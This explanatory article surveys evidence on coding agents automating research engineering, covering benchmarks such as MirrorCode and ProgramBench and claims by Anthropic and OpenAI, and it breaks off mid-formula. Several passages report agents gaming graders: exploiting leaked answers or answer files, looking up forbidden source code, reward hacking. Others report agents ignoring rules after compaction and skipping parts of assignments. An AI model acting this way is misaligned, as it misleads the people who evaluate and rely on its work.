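# Can coding agents automate research? Headline claims and what review of the code shows

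## What research engineering by coding agents is, and how it is graded

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text and code to continue the text it is given. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used coding agents. Programmers mostly use such agents to fix bugs and add features. Researchers also use them for research engineering, which means building, running and debugging experiments, but not choosing the question or judging the answer. In machine learning, this work includes loading datasets, training models and finding out why jobs crashed, and it takes up much of the working week.

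People in the field disagree about how much research engineering agents can now do unaided, and whether it counts as research. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who or what graded the agents' work.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of the mechanism. The software around the model first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in the folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message and control goes back to the user.

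Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Nobody has to specify these steps in advance, because the agent uses each result to help choose the next step.

Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, not the message that ends its turn ("I added the file you asked for"). Nothing in the basic loop checks whether the message matches the code.

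A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions and keeps it running in a loop. The choice of scaffold can greatly change a model's score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on the same 39 tasks in two scaffolds, with the same reasoning setting. It solved 94.9% in Codex and 51.3% in an academic scaffold called CORE-Agent. Another model, Opus 4.6, solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold alone doesn't explain GPT-5.4's low score there. A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and a low one may mean only that the two work poorly together.

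Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) it can handle in one call. The loop keeps adding to the prompt, so on long runs the scaffold compacts the conversation near the limit, replacing the history with something shorter. Claude Code writes a summary that keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost and advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file. In Codex, compaction now returns a list of items, including an encrypted one that users cannot read. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on six-day runs acknowledged rules about how long to explore and then ignored them, and attributes this partly to compaction.

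An agent can save room in its context window by handing parts of the job to subagents. A subagent is another instance of the model with its own context window, and it usually starts without the main conversation. It does its part of the work and sends back a summary, which the main agent relies on unless it checks the work itself.

### Which parts of a research project are engineering

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how to build a detector of distribution shift for tabular foundation models, which make predictions from tables of data. The detector should warn when new data no longer resemble the old. The project is convenient for separating the stages, though the last column is rough.

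| Stage | What it involves in the detector project | Mostly |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Deciding that shift detection is worth solving for these models | Judgment |
| Hypotheses | Guessing which signals might give a shift away | Judgment |
| Experiment design | Choosing datasets, real or artificial shifts, and rival methods | Judgment |
| Implementation | Writing the detectors and the code that compares them | Engineering |
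| Runs | Renting processors, launching jobs, repairing those that crash | Engineering |
| Analysis | Computing the statistics, then deciding what they support | Both |
| Write-up | Producing figures and a document, then deciding what a reader needs | Both |

The middle of the table can look a lot like bug fixing. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, write it down as a loop. At iteration t the agent forms a hypothesis h_t and turns it into a code change m_t. Applying the change to the previous codebase gives a new one:

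C_t = C_{t−1} ⊕ m_t

The agent runs the new code, gets a numerical result, and repeats the process. Its score after T iterations is the best result on held-out data among versions C_1 to C_T. This somewhat inflates the scores of long searches, because the same data are used to pick the best version and to score it. Zou and colleagues also record the share of iterations that run without error, which is closer to a pure measure of coding.

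Zou and colleagues chose the problem, the dataset and the measure of success for each of their eight tasks before iteration 1, even though they built the benchmark to avoid what they regard as an engineering bias in earlier benchmarks. An agent can therefore do very well at this loop without doing any of the work in the top row of the table.

### Demonstrations, automated graders and human reviewers

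The most eye-catching evidence about coding agents comes from demonstrations, such as a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. A demonstration is a single result that its producers usually choose and report. It can show that something is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens, since failed attempts tend to stay private. Kirgis and colleagues make the same complaint about AI-written conference papers, which are so easy to generate that a developer can submit many and announce the one that got in.

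An automated grader is a program, usually a set of tests, that marks an agent's output as right or wrong. It applies the same standard to every agent, and anyone can rerun it, but it only works when someone can define success in code beforehand.

A human reviewer can object to anything, including the choice of question. But expert attention is scarce (Kirgis and colleagues managed two papers), and reviewers differ. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Human review is therefore also a noisy measure, at least when it is as hurried as it is at conferences.

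### One bug report, from issue to tests

SWE-bench Verified is the best example of an automated grader because many claims about coding agents have rested on it. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as an issue, a report that users or developers file on the code-hosting site GitHub when something is broken or missing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes how it runs the test in *SWE-bench Verified*.

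Suppose a project has an open issue about a date-reading function that crashes on two-digit years. To test a model on it, Epoch AI would put the project's code in a container, an isolated Linux environment with no network access, and delete all project history after the date of the issue, because that history includes the human fix. The prompt includes the text of the issue, the available tools, the token budget and an instruction not to change the tests. The model searches for the function, reads it, perhaps writes a few lines that reproduce the crash, edits the code and tries again. When it stops or uses up its budget, the state of the code counts as its answer. The set of changes is called the patch.

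Then the grader runs unit tests on the modified code. A unit test is a short program that calls a function with a known input and compares the result with the correct one. The grade depends on the tests that came with the human fix, which the model has not seen. The issue counts as resolved if the date function now passes these tests and nothing else they cover has broken.

Such a check misses many problems. The patch might duplicate forty lines of an existing helper function, with variable names that later readers won't understand. It might break the project's style and documentation conventions. It could slow down or subtly change another function that no test covers. It may also add no test of its own, so the same bug could return unnoticed. The project's maintainers could reject the patch for any of these reasons without that affecting its score.

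Epoch AI notes that tests can also fail a conceptually correct fix because it renamed a method or returned a different data structure. It once estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's problems were faulty, even after 93 developers had screened them, and it now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed". METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, was concerned that tests overstate how useful agents are in practice, so it compared grading by tests with grading by hand on open-source tasks.

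### The first benchmarks for research

In 2024 and 2025 several groups applied this kind of grading to research. *MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury, Jaffe and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and a script places the agent's predictions on the human leaderboard. *RE-Bench* has seven research-engineering problems, scored automatically so that agents can be compared with human experts under a time limit. In *PaperBench* an agent reproduces a machine-learning paper and is marked against a rubric. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) has 270 tasks from 90 papers, which sound easier because the agent gets the original code and data. It has to reproduce the published results, and the grader compares its answers with the known ones.

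Some of these scores have since risen. The best initial result on MLE-bench was a medal in 16.9% of competitions. By February 2026 the top entry on *MLE-Bench*'s leaderboard had reached 77.8%, but its makers acknowledge that it exploits leaked test answers (in one competition a single data field gives away the outcome). The best entries not flagged for this reached 61.3%. CORE-Bench's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, declared the benchmark solved after Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and the organisers corrected several grading errors by hand. Nadgir and colleagues then went through agents' logs and found 15 faulty tasks and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that already contained it. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems. The best agent still scores 100% on the repaired version, so the benchmark does seem to be solved.

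Newer benchmarks leave more room. Terminal-Bench's set of 70 scientific tasks has a top score of 30.0%, from Claude Opus 5. UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the idea of PaperBench to chemistry, photonics, robotics and other fields with specialised simulators. Its grader deletes the agent's outputs, reruns the submitted workflow from scratch and marks only what the rerun regenerates. Each rubric item i gets a score s_i between 0 and 1 and a weight w_i, and the task score is

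R = Σ w_i s_i, with the weights summing to 1.

A full reproduction requires R above 0.9. The best of ten agent configurations achieved this on 13 of 93 tasks, although average scores ranged from 27.5% to 59.1%. Agents therefore often make partial progress but rarely complete a reproduction. One reservation is that GPT-5.6 Sol grades the items that require interpretation and is also one of the models being tested.

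### Three views of what agents can do

Agents score high on some of these tests and low on others, so informed people have come to quite different conclusions. One is that agents already do very long engineering jobs when the results are easy to check. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, is the main statement of this view. It tentatively puts the 50% time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time) at between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

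Anthropic and OpenAI go further and say that the automation of AI research itself is under way. Kirgis and colleagues cite Anthropic's June 2026 post "When AI Builds Itself" and OpenAI's announcement a month later that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that judgment has replaced engineering as the obstacle. Their agents did all the engineering that the two questions required, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

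These positions overlap more than their headlines suggest. Redwood Research also considers agents' judgment poor, and says that most AI research is not straightforwardly easy to check. The two sides disagree more about how much that matters. If a great deal of progress comes from fast, competent engineers with unremarkable taste, as Redwood suspects, then agents could speed up research considerably even while choosing experiments badly. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended work. The boundary of what can be checked may also move. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a task may look impossible to verify as much because of the limits of today's models as because of the task itself.

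Other disputes are easier to check directly. They include whether a project's maintainers would accept code that passes its tests, whether an agent's report of an experiment matches the code and data behind it, and how often long runs succeed when every run is counted. Another is whether agents that review and revise one another's work catch what the tests miss, or whether a person still has to read it.

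## The view that agents can do months of engineering when checking is cheap

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the fullest case for this view in April 2026. He had expected agents' time horizon to be about four times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's own set of tasks. By early 2026 he thought it was around twenty times longer, and he considered well over a hundred times plausible. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's. If he is right, the same agent's horizon is at least forty times longer on some software work than on other work, so a single figure for how long AI can work unaided means little.

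Greenblatt's estimate of between a month and several years is a 50% horizon for the models that anyone could use on 1 March 2026, with good prompts and a good scaffold. He assumes a budget for tokens and experiments roughly equal to what a person would cost for the same job. The estimate covers only tasks that need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. He thinks the 90% horizon is much lower. For the end of 2026, he forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon more like hours or days.

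His evidence included the C compiler that Claude wrote, unpublished results he had seen from METR and Epoch AI, and large projects he had run himself.

### Which tasks are cheap to check

Greenblatt sorts tasks by who can check the work, and when. On tasks that are easy to check, the agent can measure its own progress while it works, for instance by running tests. On others, only the company that trains the model can grade the work, for instance because it has an answer key that the agent can't see. The remaining tasks are hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops a great deal once the agent can't check its own work, and much less between tasks that only the company can grade and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

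He argues that easy checking helps in two ways. The company can train the model on easily checked tasks with an automatic score, and the agent can then spend almost unlimited effort improving its answer to a particular task. He admits that he had not properly taken both effects into account.

He also considers how much of a task can be done through small improvements. Much software is more tedious than difficult because it consists of hundreds of separate features, which an agent can add and test one at a time. Software that runs across many machines or depends on clever algorithms is harder to build this way, because somebody has to understand the whole design before the parts will work.

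### How repair lengthens a run

The agent writes tests, runs its code against them, fixes what fails, then adds more tests and repeats. It will still make bad decisions, but the next round of tests can expose many of them before they do lasting damage.

Some illustrative numbers (they are not Greenblatt's) show how much this matters. Suppose a job takes 200 steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the job, the chance of success is 0.99^200, or 13%. Now suppose the agent catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes. Only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the chance of success is 0.999^200, or 82%. With an error rate e at each step and a share r of errors repaired, the chance of getting through n steps is

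(1 − e(1 − r))^n

The table keeps e at 1% and varies only the share of mistakes that the agent repairs.

| Mistakes repaired | Success over 200 steps | Length of job with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 37% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 82% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 98% | 6,931 steps |

The agent makes as many mistakes in the bottom row as in the top one, yet it can handle a job a hundred times longer. An agent that eventually found and fixed every mistake could finish a job of any length. This is why Greenblatt believes horizons on tasks that are easy to verify now grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling easier than the one before.

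The calculation assumes that repairs take no time. That is roughly true when the tests take a few seconds, but not when each check requires training a model for a week.

It also assumes that steps are independent, so that a mistake at step 40 makes a mistake at step 41 no more likely. In real projects, they often aren't. If an agent chooses a poor structure for a program at the start, that choice will cause problems in hundreds of later steps. The same model may also write both the code and the tests. With the function that crashed on two-digit years, an agent that wrongly decides "71" means 2071 may write a function that returns 2071 and a test that expects 2071, so the test won't catch the mistake. A 90% repair rate may be realistic for slips in the code but much too high for misunderstandings of the task. Greenblatt suggests getting several AIs to write tests and improving the tests over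 time, which should help as long as the AIs don't all misunderstand the task in the same way.

Long runs can also fail for reasons that don't arise in short ones. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) cites a software benchmark by Desai and colleagues in which none of the 71 runs that compacted their context passed, compared with 8.9% of the runs that didn't compact. Compaction might have caused the failures, or runs that are going badly may last longer and so reach the point of compaction more often. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. *Benchmarking the Residual* proposes a more careful test, which measures the success rate on separate stages of a job, multiplies those rates together, and compares the product with the success rate on the whole job under a matched budget.

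Tasks also differ in whether agents can do them, and this probably matters most for Greenblatt's estimate. He notes in a footnote that his 50% mostly reflects this variation. His forecasts fit this. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, the 50% horizon would always be about 6.6 times the 90% horizon (ln 0.5 divided by ln 0.9). A 50% horizon of two working years would then imply a 90% horizon of three or four months, but Greenblatt expects hours or days.

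Whether failures are random or tied to particular tasks matters to anyone who plans to run an agent several times and keep the best result. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of failing, at least one of three attempts will succeed 87.5% of the time. If the agent instead always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others, three attempts are no better than one.

### Greenblatt's own trials

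Greenblatt tested his view by giving two huge but easily checked software projects to agents running in a scaffold he wrote. He thought each project would take humans 3 to 30 person-years, and he estimated that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects but left bugs and missing features in others. The other looked likely to end up impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. By his estimates, the agents did at most about a third of the work either project needed.

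The code quality was low. He says he has since found methods that would probably have made it mostly acceptable, though still not great. The agents also had some human help. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to build, what to measure and which infrastructure to use, and much of that guidance was reusable. Later he had to remind the agents of their priorities, tell them to clean up their code and push them to continue when they treated the work as finished. He guesses that 15 minutes of human advice a day would improve such projects a lot, because many of the mistakes were obvious even to someone who hardly knew the project.

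He also tried an AI research task, which was to improve something that others had already heavily optimised. He tentatively estimates that the agents made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. The agents had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which ones to pursue. They mostly made small adjustments and spent long periods waiting for experiments to finish.

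In AI safety research, his own field, Redwood Research's system completed fairly straightforward projects that would take an unaided person between a day and a few weeks. The main problem at first was that Claude Opus 4.5 skipped large parts of its assignments, which better prompts and scaffolding mostly fixed. Poor judgment then became the biggest obstacle, as agents made questionable choices or approved poor work. The system often compensated by doing the project far more thoroughly than a person would, which included a lot of low-value work.

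All this is one person's assessment of his own demonstrations, and he doesn't name the two software projects, so outsiders can't inspect the code. He reports that the results changed surprisingly little when he reran the projects with different prompts and settings, which makes it less likely that they came from a single lucky run. He also reports what went badly. As his argument predicts, the agents did months' worth of work where tests could guide them, but about a week's worth where they needed ideas.

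### MirrorCode

METR funded MirrorCode, a public benchmark of very similar work, and developed it with Epoch AI. Rein's *MirrorCode* (2026) announced preliminary results in April as "evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks", and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presented the full benchmark in June.

The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. There are 25 programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters (programs that run code in a given language), bioinformatics tools and compression software. The agent gets the documentation and a set of example tests, and it can run the original as often as it likes to see its output. According to Epoch AI, a task counts as solved only if the new program's text output exactly matches the original's on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests.

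A tool lets the agent score its code against the visible tests at any point without ending the run. The agent doesn't need to write its own tests, and it would be hard to design a task that is easier to check. Epoch AI holds back 34% of the tests on average to stop agents from storing the expected outputs in a table. The agent has no internet access, and the grader runs its code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so a submission that calls the original will fail. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current set-up.

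The computing budget is also unusually large. Many benchmarks allow $1 to $10 of computation per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that a single run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days with no human help.

The best-known result concerns gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees in biology, which has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks. That range is very wide, but even the low end implies a large saving. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing on a rare case in a little-used command for editing dates. They therefore did not strictly solve the task, although Epoch AI reasonably calls them near-perfect.

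The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives the overall scores at release. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. The leading models of a year earlier would have solved around 30%, all on simpler programs such as a calendar utility. Every model could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none could rebuild any in the large group, so the 19-day run presumably fell short too. Failed attempts still typically passed at least 90% of the tests. How useful they are depends on the user, since a compression program that corrupts one file in ten is useless, while a bioinformatics toolkit with one broken command may be serviceable.

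Epoch AI now keeps a leaderboard that leaves out the small programs and allows up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, so the leaderboard's figures aren't comparable with those from the release.

The main reservation is that the agents may have relied on memorised code. All the programs Epoch AI has described as targets are open source, and the models have probably seen much of the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised programs and found that agents had rebuilt several that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. It concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results but may have contributed. It expects the same abilities to carry over to unfamiliar code. This is plausible, but rebuilding known programs can't prove it.

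The work may also be atypical, since few software projects begin with a finished program that defines everything the new one should do. Greenblatt singles out replication as something agents do especially well. Because an agent can rebuild a toolkit of 40 commands roughly one command at a time, success may be weaker evidence of sustained work on a single hard problem than "2 to 17 weeks" suggests.

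### ProgramBench and the opposite result

Yang, Lieret and colleagues gave agents nearly the same assignment in *ProgramBench* (May 2026) and got a very different result. They removed the source code from 200 open-source programs and asked nine models to rebuild each program from its documentation and a copy that the agents could run but not read. No model fully solved any task. Opus 4.7 did best, but it passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs.

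The choice of model can't explain the difference, since Opus 4.7 also had the top score on MirrorCode at release. The conditions differed in several ways.

| | MirrorCode at release | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds | None |
| Limit on each run | 1 billion tokens (more for large programs), no time limit | 6 hours or 1,000 steps |
| Cost with Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 per task on average |
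| Tasks solved by Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

Program size explains some of the failures. ProgramBench includes the media converter FFmpeg and the interpreter for the PHP language, and its biggest program has 2.7 million lines of code. But the median is 8,635 lines, about half the length of gotree, and the smallest has 212. *SpecFirst* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, lists 28 of the tasks as easy, 143 as medium and 29 as hard. The size of programs like FFmpeg therefore can't explain why the nine models also failed on all the smaller ones. The rule that every test must pass can't explain it either, because most attempts didn't come close to passing them all.

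The lack of visible tests seems more important. An agent on ProgramBench could still check its work easily by running the original and its own version on the same input and comparing the outputs. Yang and colleagues audited the tasks and found no test that relied on an undocumented option. But the agent had to decide what to compare and how much, and several models did little of this checking. GPT-5.4 did little of the repeated testing and repair that Greenblatt's argument depends on. It typically used 17 commands per task and wrote nearly all its code in a single edit, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it.

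Agents chose to stop in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs. Yang and colleagues conclude that the time and step limits didn't hold the models back. That is correct in a narrow sense, but a run that stops after $4 doesn't show what the agent could do with $250. Greenblatt saw the same tendency to finish early, and his scaffold largely made up for it by keeping the agents at work. ProgramBench used a deliberately minimal scaffold so that differences between scaffolds wouldn't affect the comparison of models. Its result is good evidence of what agents did when they had to organise their own checking and decide when they were finished, but weaker evidence of what the same models could do with better elicitation. Neither benchmark varied test access, budget and scaffold separately, so we can only guess how much each contributed to the gap.

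On 12 May, six days after the date on the paper that gave the score of zero, Lieret (2026) reported in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had completed a task at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python.

Later scores may partly reflect cheating. When Yang and colleagues let four models use the internet, AI judges flagged cheating on 20–36% of tasks for three of them, mostly because the agents had looked up the original source code against instructions. The nine judges disagreed on 40–57% of these models' tasks. The main experiment blocked the internet, which removes the easiest way to cheat, but according to Snorkel AI (2026), the ProgramBench team has since reported reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the grader) even without internet access.

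ProgramBench also compares the agents' code with the original programs. Among programs that passed at least three-quarters of the tests, the agents' versions had a median of 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. The agents wrote far fewer functions, and the functions were longer. Shorter code isn't necessarily worse, and some of the difference may come from features that the agents left out. But when an agent repairs a program by testing its output, the tests give the agent no reason to improve the code's structure. This may be why Greenblatt's projects could make months of progress and still contain poor code.

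### How much AI research is cheap to check

Greenblatt thinks that little of today's AI research fits his description. The clearest case is writing a fast version of a model architecture or an experiment from a precise specification, because the agent can compare the fast version's output at small scale with that of a slow version known to be correct. He also includes building well-specified internal tools, making some AI products run more efficiently, and running some experiments with prompts and scaffolds when a good, cheap benchmark exists.

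He is unsure about two large areas. The first is building reinforcement-learning environments, the automatically scored practice tasks that companies need in great numbers for training. An agent can build one quickly, but it's hard to tell whether it is any good, and nobody knows how much harm a batch of flawed ones would do. The second is collecting and processing data, which raises similar doubts.

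Most other research fails one of his conditions. Either checking a result requires an expensive experiment, or somebody needs judgment to find the idea, set up the test or interpret the outcome. Even speeding up a full-scale training run usually doesn't meet them, although it sounds like pure engineering. Some changes that save time also slightly alter what the model learns, and the only sure way to tell whether a change has harmed the final model may be to train one.

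Greenblatt therefore expects that if agents excelled only at tasks that are easy to verify, they would speed up AI companies moderately, until some other part of the work held them back. Even so, he nearly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. Agents had improved faster than he expected, and he thinks that even partial help with research brings later advances closer. The obstacle he stresses most is the cost of experiments. An agent would need judgment as good as the best human researchers' to get as much from each expensive experiment as they do, and he thinks that is at least several years away at the current rate of progress.

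## The view that AI research is already being automated

Greenblatt drew his conclusions from publicly available models. Anthropic and OpenAI can also watch their own researchers work with unreleased models, and both say that agents now do much of the work of building new AI. Neither claims to have reached recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and trains its successor without people.

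Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the fuller argument. It says that Anthropic's engineers can give Claude a poorly specified problem and let it find the method, and that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Anthropic admits that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, but doubts that this will slow progress much, because ideas as important as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which agents do well. Even if Claude never learns to pick good problems, people who delegate everything else can direct far more work than before.

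How much this speeds up research depends on the work that agents don't speed up. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share p of a process becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose agents make 80% of a research project ten times faster. The project as a whole then goes about 3.6 times faster, and even infinitely fast agents couldn't take it beyond five. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

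### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

Anthropic calculates the figure by counting the lines of code that reach production and working out which ones came from Claude. It considers the result conservative. Its tracking misses some of Claude's code, and the remaining lines include files that other software generated, so people wrote less than 20%. The company's leaders have given a higher figure, 90% or more, which also covers scripts and experimental code.

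This figure measures who wrote the lines, not who decided what they should do. An engineer might describe a change in detail and correct Claude three times, or might give it a vague goal and accept the first result, and both changes would count as Claude's. The figure is therefore good evidence that people at Anthropic have largely stopped typing code, but much weaker evidence that they have stopped directing the work.

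The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it ignores the quality of the code. In March it also asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview, compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) also criticized the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research.

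Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were presumably useful, but if Anthropic would never have assigned someone to make them, Claude didn't save it four years of work or advance its research by four years.

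Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code sessions succeed. Another copy of Claude reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, although staff may have changed which problems they gave Claude over that period. Users also can't correct mistakes they don't notice, so a session with a hidden error could count as a success.

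In one of these open-ended problems, a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the incident. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days. Nobody had told Claude where to look, but it could test each guess by running a job, so the task was close to the kind Greenblatt expects agents to do best.

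### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the headline result that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

The word comes from a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, Anthropic placed more than 90% of its research and development at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

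When a researcher asks for a new test of a model's honesty, Claude builds and runs it, and the researcher checks the results, Claude has led the task and the researcher has supervised it. But the researcher still decided that the test was worth having. Claude could lead every such task at Anthropic without choosing any of the company's research directions.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

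So Claude both gathered the evidence and did the rating. The result could still be right, and it would be hard to get people to rate so much work. But "close human direction" and "supervision" differ only in degree, so a slight bias in Claude's favor could move a lot of work from AL3 to AL4. People outside the company could test for this by rating a sample of the same tasks. The cut-off may also make the change since February look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just below AL4 in the spring, a modest improvement in the models could have moved them all up to AL4 at about the same time.

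### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, it announced that it had reached this goal according to its own measurements. By "intern" it means a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. Its next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

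OpenAI's researchers use agents a great deal. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 each. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. These figures measure how much the agents ran, not whether the work was useful. Researchers also ran more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI points out that it had much more computing power too.

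OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a classification of AI research tasks by Epoch AI, which considered the standard American database of occupations too broad for the purpose. The classification covers deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Agents did more of every kind of task in August than in January, and their technical help and monitoring of runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a minimal part of their output. Token counts are a poor measure of decisions, because choosing an experiment takes far fewer words than programming it. But OpenAI also says people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

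An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several levels of difficulty. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

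This fits the definition of an intern, which allows for human direction, but it is further from what many people would imagine on hearing that OpenAI has an automated intern. The definition includes jobs that take a few days, and agents usually needed help even with successful jobs that would fit into a single day. The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and those may well include much of the open-ended research that is hardest to judge.

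OpenAI's most persuasive evidence may be an ordinary change in how its researchers get technical help. Posts have fallen in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the traffic. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance decline, and one stopped holding them. Researchers had found that agents could answer many of the questions they used to ask colleagues. This evidence does not rely on ratings from a model.

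### Experiments with a fixed score

The developers' case also rests on experiments in which agents worked largely alone to improve a number that someone had chosen in advance.

| Experiment | Fixed score | Human comparison | Agents' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training-code test | Speed of the code, provided it passes correctness checks | About 4× faster in 4–8 hours | About 3× in May 2025, 52× in April 2026 |
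| Anthropic's weak-to-strong project | Share of a performance gap recovered | 23% from two researchers in about a week | 97% in 800 agent-hours |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | Error on held-out text after five minutes of training | No separate human trial | About 20 useful changes out of 700 |

Anthropic repeats the training-code test with every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 achieved the threefold speed-up and Mythos Preview the 52-fold one. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and cautions against reading it as a speed-up in real training. The improvement from one model to the next on the same code is more informative. The comparison with humans is rougher because the post gives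 a person's working time but no matching time or cost for Claude.

The weak-to-strong project was more ambitious. Its question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Let F be the floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does on its own. Let C be the ceiling, which is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If the strong model reaches a score of S under weak supervision, then the share of the gap recovered is

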